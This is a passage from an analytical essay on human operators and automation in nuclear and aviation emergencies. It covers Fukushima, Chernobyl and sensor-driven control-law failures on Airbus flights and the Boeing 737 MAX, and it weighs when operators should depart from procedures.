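The crews could not tell from the pressure alone whether the cause was a leak, their own cooling or both. Several checked other readings for signs of a leak and consulted the shift supervisor before skipping the step. These precautions were sensible, but the two mistaken departures out of seven show that a plausible explanation can hide a fault. The researchers had chosen the situation for its difficulty, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often operators go wrong.

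The procedures' background document acknowledged that operators would need some judgement at this point to avoid undoing a critical step, so these crews were not defying their manual either. US law separately permits some departures in an emergency. At the first plant, by contrast, most crews did not use the discretion that the caution gave them, and such discretion helps little if operators don't recognise that they have it.

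Roth and colleagues also compared how crews in the hidden-leak emergencies divided the work. In six crews, some members looked for the leak while the others continued with the procedure. These crews took an average of 33 minutes to reach the stage of cooling down the reactor, compared with 52 minutes for the ten crews that switched back and forth between the two tasks. The crews chose their own way of working, so the faster ones may just have been better crews. Still, the result suggests that a crew can investigate without abandoning its procedure.

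In each emergency, about one crew in ten failed to identify the problem. According to the researchers, the procedures would eventually have led even these crews to actions that prevented serious core damage. One could argue that the extra reasoning was unnecessary, since the procedures were never meant to be the best response to every fault. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule this out, but they think it more likely that real accidents will sometimes combine faults in ways that procedure writers have not foreseen, and they cite actual incidents in support.

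The feedwater valve case is also relevant to whether a computer should carry out procedures. A program that followed the steps exactly as written would have closed the valves and brought the emergency back, unless the crew could stop it. For the two crews that missed the leak, however, a program that always injected at low pressure would have been right. Designers would have to decide which steps a crew may block and what the crew must check before blocking them.

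### Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi

Symptom-based procedures are of little use when operators have no instrument readings to follow. On 11 March 2011, the operators of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost power and most of their instruments.

The earthquake struck at 14:46, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. Twenty-four operators were in the control room shared by Units 1 and 2. According to the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operators waited for the shaking to stop and then began the normal shutdown procedures.

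Fuel continues to produce heat after a reactor shuts down. Unit 1 could remove this decay heat with an isolation condenser, which needed no pumps. Steam rose from the reactor into pipes that ran through a tank of water, where it condensed, and the condensed water flowed back down by gravity. The condenser had two loops, and operators could start or stop each one with a valve on its return pipe.

Both loops started automatically a few minutes after the earthquake and cooled the reactor quickly. The plant's technical specifications limited cooling to 55°C per hour, because rapid cooling stresses the steel reactor vessel. According to a timeline by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the operators closed the return valves of both loops at 15:03 to stay within this limit and keep the pressure between 6 and 7 megapascals. They then opened and closed the valve on one loop several times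 to hold the pressure steady. They were right to follow the limit while power was available and the plant was responding normally.

The return valve happened to be closed when the tsunami flooded the plant about half an hour later. The water knocked out the alternating current that drove pumps and large valves, and the direct current from the batteries that powered the instruments and controls.

The condenser had an automatic system that would close the isolation valves on both loops if it detected a broken pipe, to stop radioactive steam from escaping. The designers had set up the circuit so that a loss of control power had the same effect as a detected break. This protects people if a pipe has broken, but here the pipes were intact and the reactor needed the condenser. The valves inside the containment had motors that ran on alternating current, so how far they closed depended on the order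 in which control power and alternating current failed.

The handover from automation to operators was disorderly. The automation could not distinguish a broken pipe from a flooded battery, and it acted without the operators' consent. The same loss of power turned off the lights that showed the valves' positions. The operators, none of whom had ever used the condenser in a real emergency, were unsure whether it was working, and managers at the site's emergency centre believed for hours that it was.

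Shortly after 18:00, some battery power returned, and indicator lights showed that two valves outside the containment were closed. At 18:18, the operators opened them. They saw steam from the condenser, but it soon stopped. They feared that its tank had run dry, so they closed the return valve again at 18:25.

TEPCO's *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser* (2011) reports that the tank still held water when the site was surveyed that October. It was 65 per cent full on the loop in question and 85 per cent full on the other, compared with a normal level of 80 per cent. The survey also found no damage outside the containment that would have let the coolant escape. In a later analysis, TEPCO concluded that the condenser could have kept cooling the reactor if the operators had left the valve open.

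It is less clear how much this would have helped. Yamamoto, Narabayashi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the operating condition in Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1*, used experiments and flow simulations to show that the condenser could have removed the decay heat if it had worked properly at 18:18. But the Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves closed almost completely when the power failed, and that the condenser did not work after that. If the valves inside the containment were nearly shut, opening the outer valves could have restored only a little of the flow, and closing the outer valves again may have made little difference.

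The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization calculated that Unit 1 would not have melted down if the condenser had started within an hour of the tsunami. TEPCO (2011) quoted this result in a statement about press coverage of it. During that hour, the operators had no indicator lights to show that the condenser had stopped. Even the government's Investigation Committee later had to reconstruct the plant's behaviour from chart recordings, alarm printouts, logbooks and memos.

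The Science Council of Japan put the main blame on TEPCO, which had not prepared adequately for a long loss of both AC and DC power. A prepared crew might have understood the control circuit well enough to know that losing control power closes the isolation condenser's valves. They could then have treated the condenser as stopped until someone proved otherwise, without needing to improvise.

### Seawater at Daiichi and cables at Daini

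By the next day, the fuel in Unit 1 had melted and workers were using fire engines to pump in fresh water. When the fresh water ran short, they switched to seawater on the evening of 12 March. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office then telephoned the site manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because the government had not yet approved using seawater. Officials were discussing whether it could restart the chain reaction. TEPCO's headquarters also wanted him to wait.

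Yoshida quietly told a colleague to keep pumping no matter what he said next. He then loudly ordered a halt over the video link with Tokyo, but the pumping continued.

Yoshida deliberately disobeyed an instruction to stop injecting seawater, though he did not violate an operating procedure. His decision was reasonable given what he knew. The reactor had no other cooling, and the crew might not have been able to restart the flow after a pause. The people who wanted him to stop were further from the plant and had a weaker reason, since stopping would certainly remove the cooling, while the danger from seawater was speculative.

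Later analyses suggest that Yoshida's violation, however sound at the time, made much less difference than people first thought. TEPCO found that some of the water from the fire engines had run off through side pipes into other parts of the plant. A Japanese research institute for decommissioning reported in 2016 that almost none of it had helped to cool the Unit 1 reactor before 23 March, when workers changed the injection route. These estimates depend on models of a damaged plant, and they vary. If they are right, the case shows that a crew can choose the right action and have no instrument reading to show that it isn't working.

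The Fukushima Daini plant, about 12 kilometres to the south, faced the same earthquake and a smaller tsunami. The flood disabled most of the seawater pumps that carried away the reactors' heat. But one off-site power line still worked, and the control rooms kept their instruments, so the staff could see which reactors were heating up and how fast. Meanwhile, other systems kept water flowing into the reactors.

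The site manager, Naohiro Masuda, sent people to inspect the damage and then had them connect the surviving power supply to the pumps that could still run. About 200 workers laid some 9 kilometres of heavy cable, mostly by hand, in roughly a day. When readings showed that Unit 1 was in more urgent danger than Unit 2, Masuda reordered the work. All four reactors reached a cold, stable shutdown by 15 March.

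No procedure described this cabling, but it did not require anyone to break an important rule. Daini is evidence for improvisation, but its staff worked under much better conditions than those at Daiichi, with power, working instruments and more than a day to act. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which site had the more capable people.

### Chernobyl and the case for strict compliance

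The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 is the standard argument against giving operators full discretion, though Daini alone might seem to support it.

The operators at Chernobyl were testing an electrical safety device meant to power the emergency cooling pumps for the two to three minutes between a loss of outside power and the diesel generators taking over. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* reports that they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. They then disabled automatic safety systems connected with the steam drum and the turbine, so that the engineers could repeat the test if it failed.

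An operator had let the power drop much too far. In this type of reactor, when water turned to steam, the chain reaction sped up and made more steam. This effect, called a positive void coefficient, made the reactor unstable at low power. The operators continued the test anyway because they were running out of time to complete it.

Automatic protections exist for situations like this, when people have a goal, a deadline and a false belief about the danger. The operators only had to leave the protections connected and abandon the test when the plant left the planned conditions. Like obeying the mass limit at Tokaimura, this did not require understanding the physics.

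Chernobyl is a weaker argument for strict compliance than it first seems, because compliance protects people only if someone has identified the hazard and written a rule against it. Part of the danger was in the test plan itself, which called for disconnecting the emergency cooling. A second international review, in 1992, also put much more of the blame on the reactor's design than earlier accounts had. The control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core, and the operators had not been warned about the full danger. The review also found that some of the operators' supposed violations had not been against the rules at the time.

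### How much power to leave with the operators

In response to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the nuclear industry has tended to automate more and to give operators fewer means of stopping automatic safety functions, according to *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator. Under international guidance, these functions should handle foreseen emergencies on their own for about 30 minutes. This gives operators time to watch and think, which should keep them from jumping to conclusions. If the operators at Three Mile Island had not intervened for the first half hour, the emergency pumps would have kept running at full flow while someone looked for the leak.

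Lackman and Söderlund worry about unforeseen emergencies, and give two examples in which operators had to take over from automation that had failed. One was at the Vandellos plant in Spain in October 1989, when a turbine broke up and started a fire. The fire melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to most of the valves, and seawater flooded the reactor building. The temperature came within 5°C of the value at which the plant could have lost all cooling. But workers could still adjust the valves with handwheels, and they restored the heat removal system the next day.

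In July 2006, a short circuit outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden sent a surge through the plant's electrical system. Two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to connect, and the control room lost the signals showing the position of the control rods. After 22 minutes, operators connected the two generators by hand and could confirm that the reactor had shut down. An investigation later concluded that the core would probably have melted if all four power systems had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours.

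The two researchers chose only successes, but they note that the usual records have the opposite bias, because plants investigate accidents that operators cause and rarely document those that operators prevent. Both recoveries depended on equipment that a person could still operate after the automation had failed, rather than on breaking a rule. The study therefore recommends manual controls on automatic valves.

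Such controls matter most where designers have locked operators out. At the Swedish plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, closing the valves that isolate the reactor was almost fully automatic, and operators could intervene only if the sensor readings met certain conditions. This would stop a crew from opening the valves on a mistaken hunch. But in a power failure like the one at Fukushima Daiichi, the sensors can fail too, and a lock that depends on them may prevent a crew that has correctly understood the problem from intervening.

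## Two Airbus flights with the same frozen sensors

Faulty sensor readings can also cause an airliner's computers to block the pilot's commands. The computers of a modern Airbus normally block any command that would make the aircraft stall, relying on three small vanes on the fuselage that measure airflow direction. On two flights, in 2008 and 2014, two of the vanes froze at nearly the same angle, and the computers disregarded the third, which was working.

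The fault was almost the same on both flights, but its effects were opposite. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the computers pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall, and the crew regained normal handling by forcing the computers to revert. On XL Airways Germany flight 888T, the computers failed to prevent a real stall, then reverted by themselves while the captain was trying to recover. All seven people on board died.

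### Normal, alternate and direct law

An Airbus sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far each control surface should move and send commands to hydraulic actuators. The stick has no mechanical link to the surfaces. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a movement of the stick into a movement of the aircraft. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, lists three main laws. One of them, alternate law, has two versions, and which one applies depends on what has failed.

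| Law | Protections | Trim | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All, including stall protection | Automatic | None: this is the usual state |
| Alternate | Only some | Automatic on the flights described here | Two of the three air data computers fail |
| Direct | None | By hand | All three air data computers fail |

The triggers in the table come from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation that summarised the official report on the XL Airways crash.

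Protections are automatic functions that stop the pilot from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, for example by pulling up too sharply. Trim is the setting of the large horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which controls the aircraft's long-term balance in pitch. A smaller elevator, hinged to the stabiliser's back edge, makes quick changes of pitch. In normal law, the computers keep adjusting the stabiliser so that the pilot does not have to hold the stick forward or back. In direct law, the pilot has to adjust it with a wheel beside the thrust levers.

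An aircraft that reverts to alternate law therefore loses safeguards, but its computers still do most of the routine work. In direct law, the pilot also has to take over a job that the computers normally do unnoticed.

### How two frozen vanes outvote a working one

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the aircraft's long axis. If it becomes too large, the air stops following the top of the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls.

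Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), describes the stall protection in its interim report on the Lufthansa flight, using information from Airbus. The protection has two angle-of-attack thresholds, AlphaProt and the slightly higher AlphaMax. When the measured angle passes AlphaProt, the position of the stick sets the angle of attack directly. The computers return the aircraft to AlphaProt if the pilot releases the stick, and allow at most AlphaMax if the pilot pulls it fully back. They also stop the automatic trim from moving further nose-up. Both thresholds fall with increasing Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.

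Each vane feeds its own air data reference unit, or ADR. The computers compare the three angles with their average and reject a unit whose angle is too far from it. Suppose vanes 1 and 2 have frozen at 4.5° and the true angle, which vane 3 measures correctly, is 1.5°. The average is 3.5°, so the frozen vanes are 1° from it and the working vane is 2° from it. When two vanes agree on a wrong angle, the working vane is always twice as far from the average as they are, so the computers reject its unit first. Even before they reject unit 3, the computers use only units 1 and 2 in their calculations, unless they have rejected one of those two.

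The scheme copes with a single bad vane, unlike the original automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX. It fails when two vanes go wrong together, which can easily happen when identical vanes are in the same weather.

If the reading is frozen, the protection can activate without cause at high speed, because AlphaProt may fall below the frozen reading. At low speed, the true angle may rise to a stall without activating the protection, because the reading stays low.

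The pilots cannot easily see any of this. Their airspeed scale shows the thresholds as speeds, in coloured bands. For steady level flight, a simplified formula for the speed at AlphaProt is:

V_prot = V × √((α − α₀) / (α_prot − α₀))

V is the current speed, α the measured angle of attack, α_prot the threshold and α₀ the angle at which the wing produces no lift. If α is frozen, the displayed limit becomes a multiple of the current speed. When α_prot is well above the frozen reading, the multiple is less than one, so the limit falls as the aircraft slows and the speed never reaches it. The XL Airways crew faced this error. When α_prot falls below the frozen reading, the multiple exceeds one and the limit rises above the actual speed, as it did for the Lufthansa crew.

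### Lufthansa flight 1829

The flight left Bilbao for Munich in the rain on the morning of 5 November 2014, with 109 people on board. Eight minutes after take-off, as the A321 climbed through 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 began to freeze at an angle of about 4.5°. Some seven minutes later, near 31,000 feet, the commander noticed the AlphaProt band rising unusually fast as the aircraft turned. This is the first sign of trouble in the cockpit that the BFU reports.

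The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb so that the aircraft could accelerate. This is a sensible response when the margin above a stall appears to be shrinking, but here it made matters worse because the higher Mach number lowered AlphaProt.

He then disengaged the autopilot. The protection activates when the measured angle reaches AlphaProt if the autopilot is off, but only at 1° above AlphaProt if it is on. AlphaProt was then 4.2° and the frozen reading was 0.3° above it, so the protection activated at once and the nose dropped. Leaving the autopilot on would probably have delayed this only briefly, since the autopilot would have disconnected by itself once AlphaProt had fallen another 0.7°.

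Over 15 seconds, the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back. The nose still dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he said the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

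Full back stick worked because it told the computers to aim for AlphaMax, which was 5.8° when the trouble began, above the frozen reading. But a descending aircraft gains speed, and a higher Mach number lowers both thresholds. If AlphaMax had fallen below the frozen reading, the computers would have lowered the nose even with the stick fully back. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014), an emergency directive from the European regulator, warns that in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back cannot stop the nose-down pitching.

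The aircraft was level but not under normal control, and the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back for almost 54 minutes. The autopilot would not engage, and the trim would not move far enough nose-up to relieve him. The crew checked the indicated airspeed against tables of pitch and engine power. They searched their Quick Reference Handbook, which contains procedures for faults and emergencies, but found nothing that suited the situation. They also reset two of the flight control computers (the flight augmentation computers) one after the other, with no visible effect.

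The diagnosis came from the ground, by text message:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:11 | The aircraft automatically sends maintenance the angles from all three vanes |
| 08:24 | The crew ask whether they can reset both flight augmentation computers at once |
| 08:27 | Technicians reply that they can, but that the aircraft will then be in alternate law |
| 08:31 | The crew report the constant pull, the lack of trim and a fault message naming vane 3; technicians suggest checking the angles and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3 |
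| 08:36 | The crew switch off ADR 3, see no change and switch it on again |
| 08:52 | Technicians suggest that vanes 1 and 2 may have frozen, and propose switching off ADRs 1 and 2, which would lead to alternate law |
| 08:57 | They add that switching off ADR 2 may be enough |
| 08:59 | The crew switch off ADR 2, and the aircraft changes to alternate law |

The fault message identified the only vane that was working. The computers had already rejected ADR 3 during the descent, so switching it off could not change anything. Switching off ADR 2 left the computers with only one unit they accepted, so they reverted to alternate law and the false stall protection stopped. The commander no longer had to pull back on the sidestick, and the automatic trim worked again.

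The autopilot did too, apparently because of the earlier resets, which had seemed useless. After the resets, the flight augmentation computers no longer rejected ADR 3, so they could still use two units when the crew switched off ADR 2.

The crew continued to Munich and landed safely at 09:49. They spent most of the last hour learning how the aircraft's systems now worked and preparing for the landing. The crew and the technicians solved the problem together. The technicians had the three angles for 41 minutes before they suggested that two of the vanes had frozen. The crew supplied the symptoms and could test each suggestion while the aircraft held its altitude.

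### The procedure of 2012 and the directive of 2014

Airbus had written almost the same remedy two years earlier, after all the vanes of an A330 jammed during a climb, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection activated. The forum post *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (pacinolove, 2012) reproduces the text of the bulletin for the A320 family, which includes the A321. If full back stick could not stop the nose from dropping, crews were to keep one ADR on and switch the other two off to force alternate law.

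The bulletin also listed earlier signs, including an AlphaProt band that moved rapidly by more than 30 knots in a turn while the autopilot was on. Crews who saw this were to avoid gaining speed, level off and switch off two ADRs before the protection could activate. The Lufthansa commander described something similar, although the BFU does not report how far the band moved.

The Lufthansa crew probably did not have this procedure. Investigators suspected that the conic plates at the base of the A330's vanes had contributed to the jamming. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), the directive that made the procedure mandatory for the A320 family, therefore covered only aircraft with particular modifications. The American version, issued through the US Department of Transportation, let operators undo the change to the manual by fitting flat plates instead. For the A330 and A340, EASA's *Navigation*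 (2014) required operators to remove the procedure from the manual once they had fitted flat plates.

The BFU does not state which plates the Lufthansa aircraft had or whether the 2012 procedure ever applied to it. It reports that the crew looked for a procedure and found none that fitted. Their eventual actions resembled the 2012 procedure, but they chose them based on the technicians' diagnosis.

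This makes it wrong to call their action a violation, and the evidence does not support calling it a deviation either. The BFU's account mentions no rule that the crew broke. They looked for a procedure, asked for advice and improvised when they had no applicable instruction, much as the crew of flight 232 did. Switching off ADR 2 was bold, because it removed a safeguard from an aircraft whose behaviour they did not fully understand. But they knew in advance which control law would follow, and they had already switched ADR 3 off and on again without harm.

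The 2012 directives had a weakness because they tied the procedure to a suspected cause, the conic plates. Removing the procedure along with the plates made sense only if vanes could not freeze at the same time for other reasons. But they had done so in the 2008 XL Airways crash, after workers rinsed the aircraft with water. That crash did not involve a false activation of the protection, so the regulators had less reason to connect the two problems.

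On 8 December 2014, Airbus told A320-family operators about the hazard and issued a written emergency procedure based on the remedy improvised during the Lufthansa flight. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day, 34 days after that flight, and required operators to inform crews before they flew again. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reported that the measures also covered the larger A330 and A340.

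Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, printed the version for the A330 and A340. It gives two situations in which the crew should keep one ADR on and switch off the other two:

- In steady, wings-level flight, the AlphaProt band completely and permanently hides the band for the lowest speed that a pilot can normally select.
- At a speed above that minimum, the nose keeps dropping and backward stick does not stop it. In this case the crew must act immediately.

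Like the nuclear procedures written after Three Mile Island, this one starts from symptoms, so crews do not have to know that any vanes have frozen. Switching off any two units removes the false protection. But the remaining unit may be connected to a frozen vane, and the procedure warns that the crew may then see a wrong stall-warning speed or get a false stall warning. The crew also loses the real protection for the rest of the flight.

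Pilots in pacinolove's thread disagreed about whether this was a reasonable demand. One thought the steps were too complicated for a rare moment of high anxiety. Another replied that the rising band would give plenty of warning. Flight 1829 partly supports both views, because the commander noticed the band but the crew responded by gaining speed.

The written procedure was a temporary measure. EASA (2015) replaced the earlier A320-family directives with one that dealt with the sensors themselves, and the FAA later ordered US operators to replace certain sensors, inspect others and test the heating of those they inspected. The BFU had found no contamination, damage or defect that explained why the vanes on flight 1829 had jammed.

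### XL Airways flight 888T

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return an A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand. The lease required a flight to check the aircraft's systems. On 27 November, two XL pilots took off from Perpignan in southern France, with an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit to follow the checks. Three Air New Zealand engineers and an official from New Zealand's aviation regulator were also on board.

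Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without covering the vanes. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise, according to *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), a paper by two investigators from France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA. The vanes stopped within half a degree of each other, and the crew got no warning that they had jammed.

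A display did show one clue, a message to check the aircraft's weight. It appeared because the weight one computer estimated from the angle of attack no longer matched the weight another calculated from take-off weight and fuel burned. The crew did not notice the message, and even if they had, they would have needed to know how the estimate worked to suspect the vanes.

One of the planned checks was to slow the aircraft until the stall protection activated. Air New Zealand had based its list of checks on an Airbus programme for trained test crews. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, that programme requires a test engineer to brief the minimum speeds beforehand, and the crew to decide how they will stop the test if the protection does not work. The aviation writer James Albright, who reproduces much of the BEA's report, notes that Airbus specifies 14,000 feet for this check. The Air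 New Zealand pilot had mentioned the same height earlier in the flight.

After an air traffic controller refused to let them manoeuvre among ordinary traffic, the crew began to improvise. On the way back to Perpignan, the captain proposed doing the low-speed check later or leaving it out, but a few minutes later he began it below the clouds, at about 4,000 feet. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot told him only to pull back until the automatic thrust came on.

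The following sequence counts the seconds from the first stall warning.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −35 | The captain levels off at 3,000 feet and 136 knots; the trim starts moving nose-up |
| −7 | Speed falls through 107 knots, the minimum for the check |
| 0 | The stall warning sounds at 99 knots; the captain applies full thrust and soon pushes the stick forward |
| +10 | The computers revert to direct law, with the aircraft banked 50° to the right |
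| +15 | The wings are almost level and speed is 138 knots; the captain lets the stick return to the centre |
| +18 | The nose starts to rise again; the captain pushes fully forward |
| +31 | The stall warning returns |
| +35 | The nose is 52° up, and the computers change to a special law for abnormal attitudes |
| +62 | The recording ends, with the aircraft at 340 feet |

The frozen vanes disabled the stall protection and also allowed the automatic trim to keep moving nose-up as the aircraft slowed. With working vanes, the computers would have stopped this movement once the angle of attack reached AlphaProt. By the time of the stall warning, the stabiliser was at its nose-up stop. The limit speeds on the display were no help because they fell in proportion to the aircraft's own speed. The stall warning sounded only because vane 3, which the stall protection was not using, still worked.

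The rolling and pitching after the stall made the measured airspeeds diverge. The computers treated this as a failure of all three air data units and reverted to direct law. The reversion did not result from any detection of the frozen vanes. It switched off the automatic trim while the stabiliser was still fully nose-up, and the trim did not move again.

The captain first followed the technique pilots then learned for an approaching stall, which was to add thrust and lower the nose. Engines mounted under the wings push the nose up when thrust increases, and the stabiliser was also pushing it up. Together they overpowered the elevator, even with the stick fully forward. He could have turned the trim wheel or reduced thrust for a sustained period, but he did neither. The display showed "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", but nobody in the cockpit reacted.

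For about three seconds, the aircraft seemed to have recovered. In normal law, an Airbus in ordinary flight broadly keeps its path when the pilot centres the stick, so letting go was natural. But the aircraft was in direct law with the trim fully nose-up, so releasing the stick let the nose rise. The recorder cannot show what the captain believed, but the Flight Safety Foundation cites the BEA's finding that the pilots' conversation showed they did not understand the aircraft's behaviour.

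Less than eight minutes before the reversion to direct law, the same crew had deliberately put the aircraft into alternate law for about a minute as one of the planned checks. They were flying level at 12,000 feet, knew which law they were in, and completed the check without trouble. The check shows that these pilots could handle a reversion they had chosen and prepared for, although alternate law is easier to fly than direct law.

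### The BEA's findings and recommendation

*A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, another SKYbrary entry, reports the BEA's finding that the cause was the crew's loss of control after they improvised a demonstration of protections that could not work because the vanes were frozen. The crew did not know about the blockage, and they did not use the speeds in their own programme, which would have required them to stop before the stall. The BEA also listed the low height, the crew's failure to recognise the trim position, the rinsing of the aircraft without protecting the vanes, and the lack of rules for such flights.

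David and Sartorius write that the crew were "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protections. Someone who checks a system has to allow for its failure, but the crew waited for the protections to work and kept slowing down when they did not. Their departure from the planned height and speeds is closer to Tokaimura than to Sioux City, because a safer way of doing the job was available and they did not know how close they were to danger. Unlike the fuel workers at Tokaimura, they would have had a clear signal to stop if they had read out the minimum speeds.

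The BEA recommended that EASA study how to improve the certification standards for warnings when control laws change, or how to train crews to identify such changes and work out their "immediate operational consequences". It also asked for better training in controlling pitch near a stall.

The message did more than identify the active law. It correctly told the XL crew to use manual trim, but not that the stabiliser was at its limit or that more thrust would raise the nose further. They would have had to work this out within seconds while the aircraft rolled from side to side. A better message might name the most urgent consequence, for example that the trim is fully nose-up. The BEA did not test such a message, and a crew in that situation might have missed it too.

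David and Sartorius point out that a recommendation does not guarantee action. They report that EASA later published a safety bulletin on check flights, but they do not say what became of the study on reversions.

### Timing, trim and warning

These two flights are easier to compare than most accidents because both had frozen vanes, but almost every other condition differed when the automation reverted to a lower level.

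| | Lufthansa 1829 | XL Airways 888T |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the reversion | The crew switched off ADR 2 on advice from the ground | The airspeed readings diverged |
| New law | Alternate, with automatic trim | Direct, without automatic trim |
| Height | About 27,000 feet | About 2,600 feet |
| State of the aircraft | Level and under control | Banked 50° after a stall, with the trim fully nose-up |
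| Warning | Technicians had twice mentioned alternate law | A message appeared during the attempted recovery |

On the Lufthansa flight, the reversion removed a function that was doing harm and restored automatic trim. On the XL flight, it removed a function that might have helped, at a critical moment. Whether a lower level of automation is safer or more dangerous therefore depends on what the automation was doing just before it stopped and the state in which it left the aircraft. The XL crew, for example, inherited a stabiliser setting that the automatic trim had built up over 35 seconds.

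This suggests that designers should make a system either return the controls to neutral before it hands over or tell the operator clearly that they are not neutral. A computer may be unable to return them to neutral in an emergency, because moving the stabiliser automatically using doubtful data could itself cause an accident.

The two flights cannot show which difference mattered most. The XL crew might have found the trim wheel if they had been higher, or might not have needed it if the automatic trim had been working. Nobody can know whether flight 1829 would have crashed without the reversion. The reversion ended a serious and possibly growing danger, but the commander had stopped the descent in normal law 54 minutes before the crew switched off ADR 2, and the vanes came free by themselves during the later descent to Munich.

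Two flights are also too few to show how often reversions help or harm. The BFU was still collecting airlines' data on how often vanes stick in flight, to estimate the probability of a similar incident. It warned that the airlines analysed their data in different ways.

### Air France flight 447

Height, a reasonable trim setting and a prompt reversion do not guarantee recovery either. On 1 June 2009, six months after the crash near Perpignan, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers correctly detected that the speeds were unreliable and reverted to alternate law. The aircraft was still in cruising flight when the pilots took over.

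A co-pilot on Air France 447 pulled the nose up. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011) reports that the aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet and that the stall warning once sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Stall protection would have limited the effect of pulling back in normal law, but it was lost in alternate law. AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) adds that the warning sounded more than 70 times, while the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack between 35° and 45°. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

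The trim was not at an extreme when the pilots of flight 447 took over. But automatic trim still works in this form of alternate law, and as the co-pilot kept pulling, it moved the stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. No alert drew the crew's attention to this. On the XL flight, by contrast, the loss of automatic trim left the stabiliser at its limit. A partial reversion can be harder to understand than a complete one, because pilots have to remember which functions remain.

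The BEA cited several factors in the crew's response. Occupational Health & Safety reports that the co-pilots had no training for the situation, and long hours on autopilot give pilots little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, much as Bainbridge predicted. The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, may also have misled the crew, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), but investigators had to reconstruct its commands because the recorder had not stored them. The BEA's final report, as quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *Korean, Asiana, and the TPAC JV*, also cites the difficulty of understanding what a reversion to alternate law without stall protection implies.

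Unlike the Lufthansa crew, these pilots had a procedure for their situation. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed uses known combinations of pitch and thrust to keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of their airspeed readings with that procedure. They needed to recognise the problem and follow the instructions, but after the reversion they were free to do something else.

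## The Boeing 737 MAX before and after its redesign

On the two Airbus flights with frozen sensors, the computers took readings from three vanes and used the wrong two. The Boeing 737 MAX had two vanes, but one of its automatic functions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used only one of them. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights that crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

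The evening before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but this did not prevent the crash.

### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

A 737 pilot pulls or pushes a control column to move the elevators, while an electric motor moves the stabiliser. Both pilots and computers can run this motor, the pilots by using thumb switches. Pilots can also move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel beside each seat. Two cut-out switches remove power from the motor. On the MAX, either one disables both the automatic trim and the thumb switches.

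KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigation of the first crash, explains why Boeing added MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. Regulations did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

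In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move it further at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°, out of a full nose-down travel of 4.2°.

The limit applied to each activation, with no limit on the total. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS and the pilots could go round in a loop:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, and the column became heavy.
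2. The pilot used the thumb switches to trim nose-up, which stopped MCAS and reset it.
3. The pilot released the switches, and MCAS waited five seconds.
4. The reading was still high, so MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The designers assumed that pilots would fully restore the trim after each MCAS activation. A pilot who reversed only 2° of every 2.5° would leave half a degree of nose-down trim each time. Two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit of travel. MCAS activated again only because the pilots had used the thumb switches to correct the trim.

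On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### Why one sensor seemed enough

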